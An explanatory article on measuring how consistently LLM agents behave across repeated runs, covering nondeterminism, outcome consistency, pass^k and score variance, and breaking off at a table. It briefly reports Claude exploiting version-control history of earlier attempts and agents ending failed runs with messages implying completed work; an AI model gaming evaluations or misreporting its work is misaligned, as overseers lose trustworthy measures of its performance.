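# Measuring how consistently LLM agents behave across repeated runs

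## Repeated runs of an agent and why they differ

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task step by step. It picks an action, such as searching a folder or calling an online service, reads the result, and picks the next action. Two attempts by the same agent at the same task often differ. One may succeed where the other fails, cost twice as much, or reach the same answer by another route. Measuring consistency means running the agent several times under conditions as similar as possible and quantifying those differences, because a single run cannot show whether the agent would succeed again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most researchers still run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks that succeeded.

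### Agents, tasks and runs

For measurement purposes, an agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, which is the program around the model. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, supplies instructions and tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, feeds back the results and determines when the run ends. Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a pair of model and scaffold, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

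A task is a problem with fixed inputs and a success criterion. A run is one complete attempt at the task, started afresh. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". Files left over from one run can help or hinder the next, so each run needs a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version-control history of earlier attempts.

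The trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent did in a run, and researchers keep it at different levels of detail. Bjarnason and colleagues record every token (the word or word fragment that a model reads and writes), including those in tool output. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, keeps the sequence of tool calls, with their names and arguments, and the final reply. A coarser record lists only the type of each action, such as "search" or "edit". The level of detail affects how consistent an agent appears, since two runs that differ in almost every token can have the same list of action types.

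A grader gives a verdict on a finished run. It may be code, a second language model working from a rubric, or a person. It may examine the trajectory or the final state of the environment, and the two can conflict. For example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

A benchmark is a collection of tasks with their graders. Four benchmarks recur in the research on consistency:

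- SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can resolve 500 real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, with unit tests as the grader.
- GAIA tests a general assistant on questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps.
- τ-bench tests a customer-service agent that must talk to a simulated user, follow a company's policy and leave a shop's or airline's database in the correct state.
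- HotpotQA tests question answering that requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

Running each of *T* tasks *K* times produces a table with *T* rows and *K* columns, and all the measures of consistency start from this table. Each cell describes one run. It holds an outcome $y_{t,k}$, equal to 1 if run *k* of task *t* passed and 0 if it failed. It may also hold a graded score, the resources that the run consumed (tokens, money, time, steps) and the sequence of actions. The simplest summary of a row is the per-task success rate,

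$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{t,k},$$

the share of the task's runs that passed. It estimates the agent's true chance of passing, and with few runs it does so coarsely: at *K* = 5 it can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

Budgets limit how many tasks researchers can test and how often they can repeat them. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 500 tasks ten times for each configuration they tested. Yagubyan ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models, for a total of 1,140 runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times each.

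### Where the differences come from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes of variation by the layer of the system at which they enter, from the choice of a single token out to live databases and websites. The innermost layer is sampling. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

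$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\theta}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\theta}}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%; at temperature 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs can choose differently at any temperature above zero. At temperature zero, by convention, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

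Setting the temperature to zero usually does not make runs identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the differences to rounding in the model's arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

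Thinking Machines Lab shows that a model's output can differ between runs because the server's batch size changes. A server groups the requests that arrive together and processes them at once, and its low-level routines split up long sums differently for small and large batches. The arithmetic applied to a user's request therefore varies slightly with how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. The resulting errors are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can decide which one scores higher. A popular explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. The lab shows that this does not happen when a model generates text, and that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time.

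To measure the effect, the company asked one open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

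This fix slows generation. In the company's own test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. The widely used serving programs SGLang and vLLM have since adopted the method, according to *LLM-42* (2026), but the paper describes it as a poor fit for everyday service. In one test, a single request that required determinism slowed its whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. Deterministic generation is still used mainly for debugging and verification. People who use a model through a commercial API generally cannot control batching, and according to *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with personal files, hosted agents may vary even when the prompt and every visible setting stay fixed.

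In a chatbot, a stray token may change only the wording. An agent's scaffold turns the text into an action, and the result of that action enters the prompt for the next step, so a small difference can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified in which an agent had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In one run, the first command searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, and the agent put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the other, the first command searched the whole directory, and the run passed.

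How often this flips an outcome varies widely. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build web applications, measured it incidentally by comparing an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user. The simulated user stepped in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts took place under the same conditions, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail at temperature zero. In *MemCode* (2026), repeated runs of a memory system on 1,540 questions, also at temperature zero, differed by at most 13 correct answers. This is a net difference, so more answers may have changed, because flips from right to wrong can cancel out flips from wrong to right. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) similarly cautions that steady totals on web tasks can hide large noise on individual tasks.

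Some strong agents seem to perform consistently on individual tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. This is probably because most of the tasks were either well within the agent's ability or well beyond it, so chance rarely affected the outcome.

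#### Tools, users and graders

Runs can also differ because of things outside the model. Web pages may load slowly, servers may return errors, and search results and database values may change. Hydari and Iqbal observe that fixing the seed of the random-number generator, which makes a model's sampling repeatable when everything else is equal, does not stop a web page from changing. The prompt may also change unnoticed if the scaffold fills it with documents from a search or notes from a memory store.

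The machine an agent runs on can also make its results vary. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which the system killed any run that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under these strict limits and 0.5% with no limits. These figures compare different set-ups rather than repeated runs of the same one, but strict limits can also make repeated runs differ, because a brief memory spike may occur in one run and not in another. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, though it did not measure the effect.

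Experimenters can remove much of this variation. Yagubyan built ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which leaves only the sources of variation other than sampling.

Simulated users are a deliberate source of variation. The original *τ-bench* experiments (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) ran the agent at temperature 0 and the language model that played the customer at temperature 1. The database responds the same way to the same command every time, but the customer words the request differently in each conversation. An agent's consistency on τ-bench therefore includes its ability to cope with rephrasing. This suits a company that wants to know how the agent will treat its customers better than a researcher who wants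 to isolate the agent's own randomness, because a failed run may result from something the simulated customer said.

The last source of variation is the grader. Unit tests and database comparisons normally give the same verdict on the same result, but a language model acting as judge can give different verdicts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for agents that work with images, uses both kinds of grader. Code checks whether the run made the expected changes to a simulated device, and a language model judges from the trajectory whether the agent completed the task correctly. According to *MemCode*, small differences between repeated runs can arise when an automatic judge rules on a borderline answer. Some apparent inconsistency in the agent may therefore come from the judge. Grading one stored trajectory several times would reveal the judge's inconsistency,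 because the agent's behavior is then fixed.

### One task, five runs

As an example of the table of runs, suppose an agent makes five attempts to fix the same bug in a program. It can search the code (S), read a file (R), edit a file (E) or run the tests (T). A grader decides whether each run passes and gives it a score between 0 and 1.

| Run | Actions | Outcome | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
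| 1 | S R E T | pass | 1.0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | S R E T | pass | 0.9 | 24,000 |
| 3 | R S E T | pass | 1.0 | 22,000 |
| 4 | S R E T E T | fail | 0.6 | 50,000 |
| 5 | S E T | fail | 0.4 | 14,000 |

The agent succeeded in three of the five runs, a per-task success rate of 0.6. Runs 1 and 2 took the same actions in the same order, but run 2 used a fifth more tokens and scored slightly lower. Run 3 had the same actions as run 1 but began with reading instead of searching. In run 4 the agent edited and tested a second time, used more than twice as many tokens as in any other run, and still failed. In run 5 it used the fewest tokens and never read a file before editing.

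Whether these five runs count as consistent depends on the column.

| Measure | Column | Question about the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Outcome | How far do the runs agree on pass or fail? |
| pass^k and pass@k | Outcome | How likely is it that all of *k* runs pass, or that at least one does? |
| Score spread | Score | How widely do the scores scatter? |
| Resource consistency | Tokens | How large is the variation in use compared with the average? |
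| Distributional trajectory consistency | Actions | How similar is the mix of actions, whatever their order? |
| Sequential trajectory consistency | Actions | How similar is the order of the actions? |

Runs 1 and 3 have the same mix of actions but in a different order, so the actions column needs two measures. The intraclass correlation requires more than one row because it is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task.

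## Whether the agent passes or fails the same tasks each time

Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of a task agree on pass or fail. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, given the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers with the same claim could then get different answers, which would harm the airline's reputation and might expose it to legal claims. Overall accuracy, the per-task success rate averaged over all tasks, does not reveal this problem. An agent that always handles the same 60% of requests correctly has the same accuracy as one that has a 60% chance of handling each request correctly.

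### From agreement between two runs to a score

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent. Two runs both pass with probability $p^2$ and both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the chance that they agree is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 = 1-2p(1-p).$$

This chance never falls below one half, because even an agent that passes at random half the time produces matching outcomes in half of all pairs. Doubling the chance of agreement and subtracting one gives a scale that starts at zero:

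$$2\left[1-2p(1-p)\right]-1 = 1-4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2.$$

Rabanser and colleagues now define outcome consistency as the average of this quantity over all *T* tasks, with the observed success rate in place of the unknown *p*:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+(2\hat p_2-1)^2+\cdots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

The score is 1 if each task's runs either all pass or all fail, and 0 if exactly half of each task's runs pass.

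In the five-run example the success rate is 3/5, so the task scores (6/5 − 1)² = 0.04. A task with two passes and three failures would get the same score, since the formula treats agreement on failure like agreement on success. With five runs, a task can score only 1 (all runs agree), 0.36 (one run differs) or 0.04 (two runs differ), so a single differing run lowers a perfect score by almost two thirds.

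The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so two failed runs count as agreeing even if one left a customer's record untouched and the other deleted it.

### The earlier formula

Princeton's *Methodology*, the web page that documents the group's metrics, gave a different formula as of March 2026. With $s_t^2$ for the sample variance of a task's outcomes, the task's score was

$$1-\frac{s_t^2}{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}.$$

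The group added a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. It also clipped the score to between 0 and 1, so negative values became 0.

The idea was to compare the variance that the agent showed with the largest variance possible at its success rate. But outcomes that can only be 0 or 1 have just one possible variance at any given success rate. The squared deviations of *K* such outcomes from their mean always add up to $K\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$. The sample variance divides this sum by *K* − 1, so, leaving aside the tiny constant,

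$$\frac{s_t^2}{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}=\frac{K}{K-1}$$

for every task with at least one pass and one failure. This ratio is always slightly above 1, so the formula gives a slightly negative number, which clipping turns into 0. If all runs agree, the variance is zero and the task scores 1.

In the five-run example, the sample variance is 0.3 and $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$ is 0.24, so the ratio is 1.25. The formula gives −0.25, which is clipped to a score of 0. A task with four passes in five runs would also score 0, as would one with 19 passes in 20 runs. Averaged over a benchmark, the earlier formula gives the share of tasks whose runs all pass or all fail.

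That share is useful, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. A task that an agent passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of unanimous outcomes over five runs and only a 12% chance over 20. The agent would seem less consistent merely because it was tested more often. Rabanser and colleagues use the $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ formula in the final version of their paper and thank readers for finding a mistake in the calculation. Scores from the earlier formula are best read as shares of unanimous tasks.

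### Few runs make the score too high

The corrected measure has a bias of its own. Consider a task that the agent passes with probability one half, so that its true outcome consistency is 0. Over five runs, the outcomes divide three to two with probability 20/32, four to one with probability 10/32, and five to zero with probability 2/32. The average score is

$$\tfrac{20}{32}(0.04)+\tfrac{10}{32}(0.36)+\tfrac{2}{32}(1)=0.2.$$

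Chance alone makes the agent look somewhat consistent. Over $K$ runs of a task with true success probability $p$, it raises the measured consistency by $4p(1-p)/K$ on average, which is four times the sampling variance of the observed success rate.

The excess comes from comparing each run with itself. If a run may be paired with itself, the five runs in the example form 25 ordered pairs, and 13 of them agree, a share of 0.52. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives the score of 0.04. But five of the agreeing pairs match a run with itself, so they always agree. Among the 20 pairs of different runs, only eight agree, a share of 0.4, and the score becomes −0.2. A negative score looks strange for a single task, but the average of such scores over many tasks is unbiased.

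The same correction works for a whole benchmark. If $C$ is the score from *K* runs per task, the unbiased version is

$$C_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{K\,C-1}{K-1}.$$

An agent with a true outcome consistency of 0.5 would score about 0.6 with five runs per task, 0.55 with ten and 0.525 with 20. If every agent in a study gets the same number of runs, the bias does not change their expected ranking. It matters more when someone compares a five-run study with a 20-run study, or reads a score of 0.2 as evidence of some stability.

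### How accuracy limits the score

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability measures to be independent of capability, so that a consistency score does not just repeat an accuracy score. They originally argued that outcome consistency achieved this because it divided the variance by *p*(1 − *p*). The corrected formula in effect divides the variance by 1/4 for every task, so that argument no longer applies.

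If an agent's runs on a single task are independent, any score for the consistency of its pass/fail outcomes is a function of its success rate on that task. Each run can only pass or fail, so the chance of passing determines everything about how the outcomes vary.

Across a whole benchmark the separation is partial. Let *a* be the overall accuracy. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

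$$C_{\text{out}}=(2a-1)^2+4\,\mathrm{Var}_t(p_t),$$

where the last term is the variance of the success rates between tasks. It is zero if the agent has the same chance on every task, and largest if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Since a variance cannot be negative, accuracy sets a lower limit on outcome consistency.

| Overall accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
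|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The same limits apply at low accuracy. An agent that passes 10% of its runs scores at least 0.64, and an agent that always fails scores the maximum of 1.

These limits can distort comparisons between an older and a newer agent. If an agent's chance of success rises from 60% to 90% on every task, its outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.64. Its runs do agree more often, but only because it has become more accurate. An improvement can also lower the score. If an update gave an agent that always fails a 30% chance of success on every task, its score would drop from 1 to 0.16, although few users would prefer the old version.

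Even so, agents with the same accuracy can differ on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent always fails the same tasks, developers can study those tasks or avoid giving them to the agent, but they can't if the failures move from task to task. They also reject the objection that a capable enough agent would be consistent anyway, arguing that this holds only near perfect accuracy and that agents are still far from it on realistic benchmarks. This reply is convincing at 60% accuracy, where outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but weaker at 99%, where it can only be between 0.96 and 1.

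The *cua-speedrun* tests of GPT-6 Astra fall in between. Only two of the 50 desktop tasks had mixed results, and the agent's accuracy was 87%, counting full credit as a pass. At that accuracy the score could have been as low as 0.55, but it was 0.97. It was this high partly because of the agent's accuracy and partly because so few tasks had mixed results.

Outcome consistency is therefore most informative when it is reported with accuracy and the agents being compared are about equally accurate. The intraclass correlation, which the next section explains, removes the lower limit.

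### pass^k and pass@k

A company that wants to use an agent may care less about whether its runs agree than about whether every run succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this in June 2024, together with τ-bench. Pass^k is the chance that all of *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. They modeled it on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which researchers already used for code generation. Pass@k suits code generation because unit tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. A customer-service agent usually has no such test, and the customer gets the result of the first attempt.

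If the agent passes task *t* with probability $p_t$, and its runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^k,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right].$$

At *k* = 1 both equal the overall accuracy. As *k* grows, pass^k falls or stays level, and pass@k rises or stays level.

The true probabilities are unknown, so Yao and colleagues estimate both quantities from success counts. Suppose $c_t$ of the *K* runs of task *t* succeeded. There are $\binom{K}{k}$ ways to choose *k* of the runs, and $\binom{c_t}{k}$ of these choices contain only successes. Likewise, $\binom{K-c_t}{k}$ choices contain only failures. The estimates are

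$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\frac{\binom{K-c_t}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}.$$

In the five-run example, runs 1, 2 and 3 passed. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs passed in three of these pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3), so pass^2 is 3/10. Only the pair of runs 4 and 5 contains no pass, so pass@2 is 9/10.

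| *k* | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, instead of counting, gives an estimate that is too high on average. For pass^2 it gives 0.6² = 0.36 instead of 0.3. Outcome consistency is too high for the same reason, which is that the same run can count twice. The error can become large when *k* is large. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, but estimating that chance this way from 20 runs gives 26% on average.

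The counting method cannot estimate pass^k when *k* is larger than the number of runs. When *k* equals the number of runs, a task counts only if every run passed, so a task that passed 19 of 20 runs scores zero, the same as one that never passed.

Outcome consistency follows directly from the first two values of pass^k. Expanding $(2p-1)^2$ gives $4p^2-4p+1$, and therefore

$$C_{\text{out}}=4\,\text{pass}^2-4\,\text{pass}^1+1.$$

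Readers can calculate outcome consistency from any published pass^1 and pass^2. In the five-run example, the counting estimates are 0.6 for pass^1 and 0.3 for pass^2, so the formula gives 4(0.3) − 4(0.6) + 1 = −0.2, the same unbiased value as above.

#### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each pass 60% of their runs on a set of ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any of the ten on each run.

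| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 36% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| pass@2 | 60% | 84% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can tell when it has succeeded. If a reliable test exists and attempts are cheap to run, the erratic agent is better, because it solves almost every task within five attempts, while the steady agent always fails the same four. If the agent issues refunds and no one checks the result, the steady agent is safer, because its operator can find out which requests it handles badly and send those to a person.

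The example also shows why accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of its runs on τ-bench's retail tasks. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so GPT-4o's successes were concentrated on tasks that it passed nearly every time. They presented the fall from 61% to 25% as a sign of unreliability, which is also a fair reading.

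Success counts also help to find faulty tasks, because a task that an agent always fails may itself be at fault. While building the retail part of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo. They checked every task with a success rate at or near zero to make sure that the instructions for the simulated customer allowed only one correct result.

### What 20 runs per task show

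Recent models differ in much the same way as the steady and the erratic agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times (10,140 runs per model). As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user and works with a database. A run passes only if the database ends up in exactly the expected state, and 30 of the tasks also set a requirement for the agent's final reply.

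The table gives the results for eight of the models, in order of accuracy.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 86.8% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 88.6% | 102 | 58 |
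| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 38 | 54 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% | 0 | 378 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by pass@1 but second by pass^20. It passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs, failed 147 in all 20 and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that is almost as accurate, had mixed results on 408. Of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, 78% were on tasks that it passed all 20 times, compared with 23% for Kimi-K3. However, Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model in the study (all but 31), so it would be the better choice if a dependable check could select the successful attempt.

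Repeated runs also reveal a difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, which are about equally accurate. The 95% confidence intervals for their pass@1 overlap almost entirely (63–70% and 62–69%), but those for pass^20 are far apart (43–52% and 27–35%).

The pass^20 figures do not all appear to come from the same method. Li and colleagues state that they use the shortcut, raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, because the counting method gives zero for every task with even one failure and so provides little information about difficult tasks. Most of the published figures fit this description, but Claude Opus 5's figure of 47.53% matches the counting method's result, 241 of 507 tasks. The shortcut would have given a higher figure because some of that model's other tasks had mixed results. The counts of tasks passed in all 20 runs avoid this problem and rank the eight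 models in the same order as pass^20, with Mistral-Large-3 last.

The results also include a real example of the problem with counting unanimous tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Mistral-Large-3 each had unanimous runs on 378 tasks, so the earlier Princeton formula would give both a score of 0.75. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 of those tasks, while Mistral-Large-3 passed none. The corrected formula does not solve this problem, because Mistral-Large-3's accuracy of 4.7% alone guarantees it a score of at least 0.82. Its pass^20 of zero better reflects its usefulness.

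Some of the variation in these runs comes from the simulated user rather than the agents. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 for most agents and 0.3 for the simulated user, so the user's wording changed from run to run. It also sometimes made things up. Two language models acting as judges audited 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. The rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% with another. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked. Still, an invented detail from the user could make an agent fail a task it would otherwise pass, and this may have affected some agents more than others.

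Whether a run passes depends on what the grader checks. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models and found that 85% ended with a normal closing message. In 81%, the agent had also used at least one tool that changes the database, so the run looked like completed work. But in nearly every case, the database held a wrong value, lacked a required change or contained an unwanted one. A grader that read only the closing message would have passed most of these runs and overstated the agents' accuracy. It would also have recorded many tasks with mixed results as consistent successes, raising the agents' measured outcome consistency.

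## How far graded scores and benchmark totals vary

Pass/fail scoring gives no credit for partial work, so some benchmarks also give each run a graded score, such as the share of requirements it met. One task's scores may vary widely between runs while the benchmark total barely changes. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the spread on a typical uncertain task can be more than 20 times the spread of the total.

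### Scores on a single task

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. For *K* runs with scores $x_k$ and mean $\bar x$, it is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar x)^2}.$$

The scores in the five-run example are 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.78. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.288. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.27.

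The range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, here 0.6. It is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of runs, because another run can widen it but never narrow it. If scores follow a bell curve, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations over three runs, 2.3 over five, 3.1 over ten and 4.5 over 50. Comparing the range from three runs with the range from ten is therefore misleading.

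A percentile is the score below which a given percentage of runs fall. The middle 80% of runs lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the gap between these two does not keep growing as runs are added, but estimating them well takes dozens of runs. With five runs, the only useful percentile is the 50th, the median, which is 0.9 in the example. The median is higher than the mean because the two failed runs pull the mean down.

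Scores on some tasks vary greatly from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 professional tasks in 23 real web applications, such as accounting and personnel systems. Each task's score is the weighted share of its checkpoints that the agent passed. The researchers reset the applications to the same state before every run.

| Task | Model | Scores in three runs | Standard deviation |
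|---|---|---|---|
| Staff grievance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21, 0.68, 0 | 0.35 |
| Expense claim | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Expense claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Expense claim | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 |

None of these 12 runs passed every checkpoint, so a strict pass/fail grader would have failed all 12, and all four models would have had a perfect outcome consistency of 1.

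The scores on the expense claim fall into two groups, one at 0.1 and one at 0.7 to 0.8. Qwen's mean of 0.53 lies between them and doesn't match the score of any of its runs. Shi and colleagues attribute such splits to early choices that an agent cannot undo in time, such as spending 50 steps on an unfamiliar form. A mistake at one checkpoint can also lose points at later ones. In another task, an agent created a customer record of the wrong type. The checkpoint for that record was worth 3% of the points, but the agent lost 30% because later invoices and payments were attached to the wrong customer.

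Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases are probably more extreme than most. For the four models they tested repeatedly, the best of three runs scored about 0.08 higher than a single run across the whole benchmark. If scores from repeated runs followed a bell curve, that difference would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 on a typical task.

### Why totals vary less than tasks

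A benchmark total is an average over many tasks, so lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel out. If an agent passes task *t* with probability $p_t$, the variance of its outcome (the square of the standard deviation) is $p_t(1-p_t)$. This is zero if the agent always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it passes half the time. When the outcomes of different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The standard deviation of the share of *T* tasks passed in one run is then

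$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t)}.$$

If $p_t(1-p_t)$ averages 0.1 over 500 tasks, the variances sum to 50, and the benchmark total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. A single task with a variance of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. For graded scores, the variance of each task's score replaces $p_t(1-p_t)$.

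Readers can get the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ from published results, because it equals pass@2 minus pass@1. For each task, the difference is $1-(1-p_t)^2-p_t=p_t(1-p_t)$.

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding scaffold, reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The totals ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one of the six runs, so the set of solved tasks changed considerably between runs. Its pass@1 was 17.9% and its pass@2 was 23.9%, so the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ is 0.06 and the expected standard deviation of the total is 1.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the six totals would be this close together by chance in only about one in 50 such experiments.

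A few benchmark totals give a poor estimate of how much totals vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this with a simulation of five runs on 100 tasks, with a 50% chance of passing each task. An estimate of the variance from the five totals is about 500 times as variable as one from the results on each task. The difference is smaller when success rates are far from 50%, but it is still more than thirtyfold at 90%.

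The calculation from task results works only if task outcomes are independent within a run. Sampling each answer separately satisfies this condition, as Wang notes. A slow server or an unannounced model update during one run violates it, because it affects many tasks at once. Even weak correlations matter on a large benchmark. If the outcomes of every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation in the 500-task example would rise from 1.4 to 3.5 points. When repeated totals vary much more than the task results imply, something probably changed between the runs.

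In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 tasks, made by pairing each of 16 scenarios with a neutral and a rude simulated user. The agent's overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But on half the tasks, the verdicts from automatic checks of the finished work differed between runs.

| Runs passed out of five | Number of tasks |
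|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

From these counts, the average of $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$ is 0.1025. Multiplying by 5/4 to correct for the small number of runs gives 0.128, and the formula then gives a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the pass rate. The index moved so little because the pass rate is one of its six equally weighted parts, so a 6.3-point change in the pass rate moves the index by about one point. Even at that weight, the checks accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. Combining several scores into one index can make an agent look steadier than it is at completing tasks.

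### Ten repetitions of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this kind, combining three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten totals, in percent.

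| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
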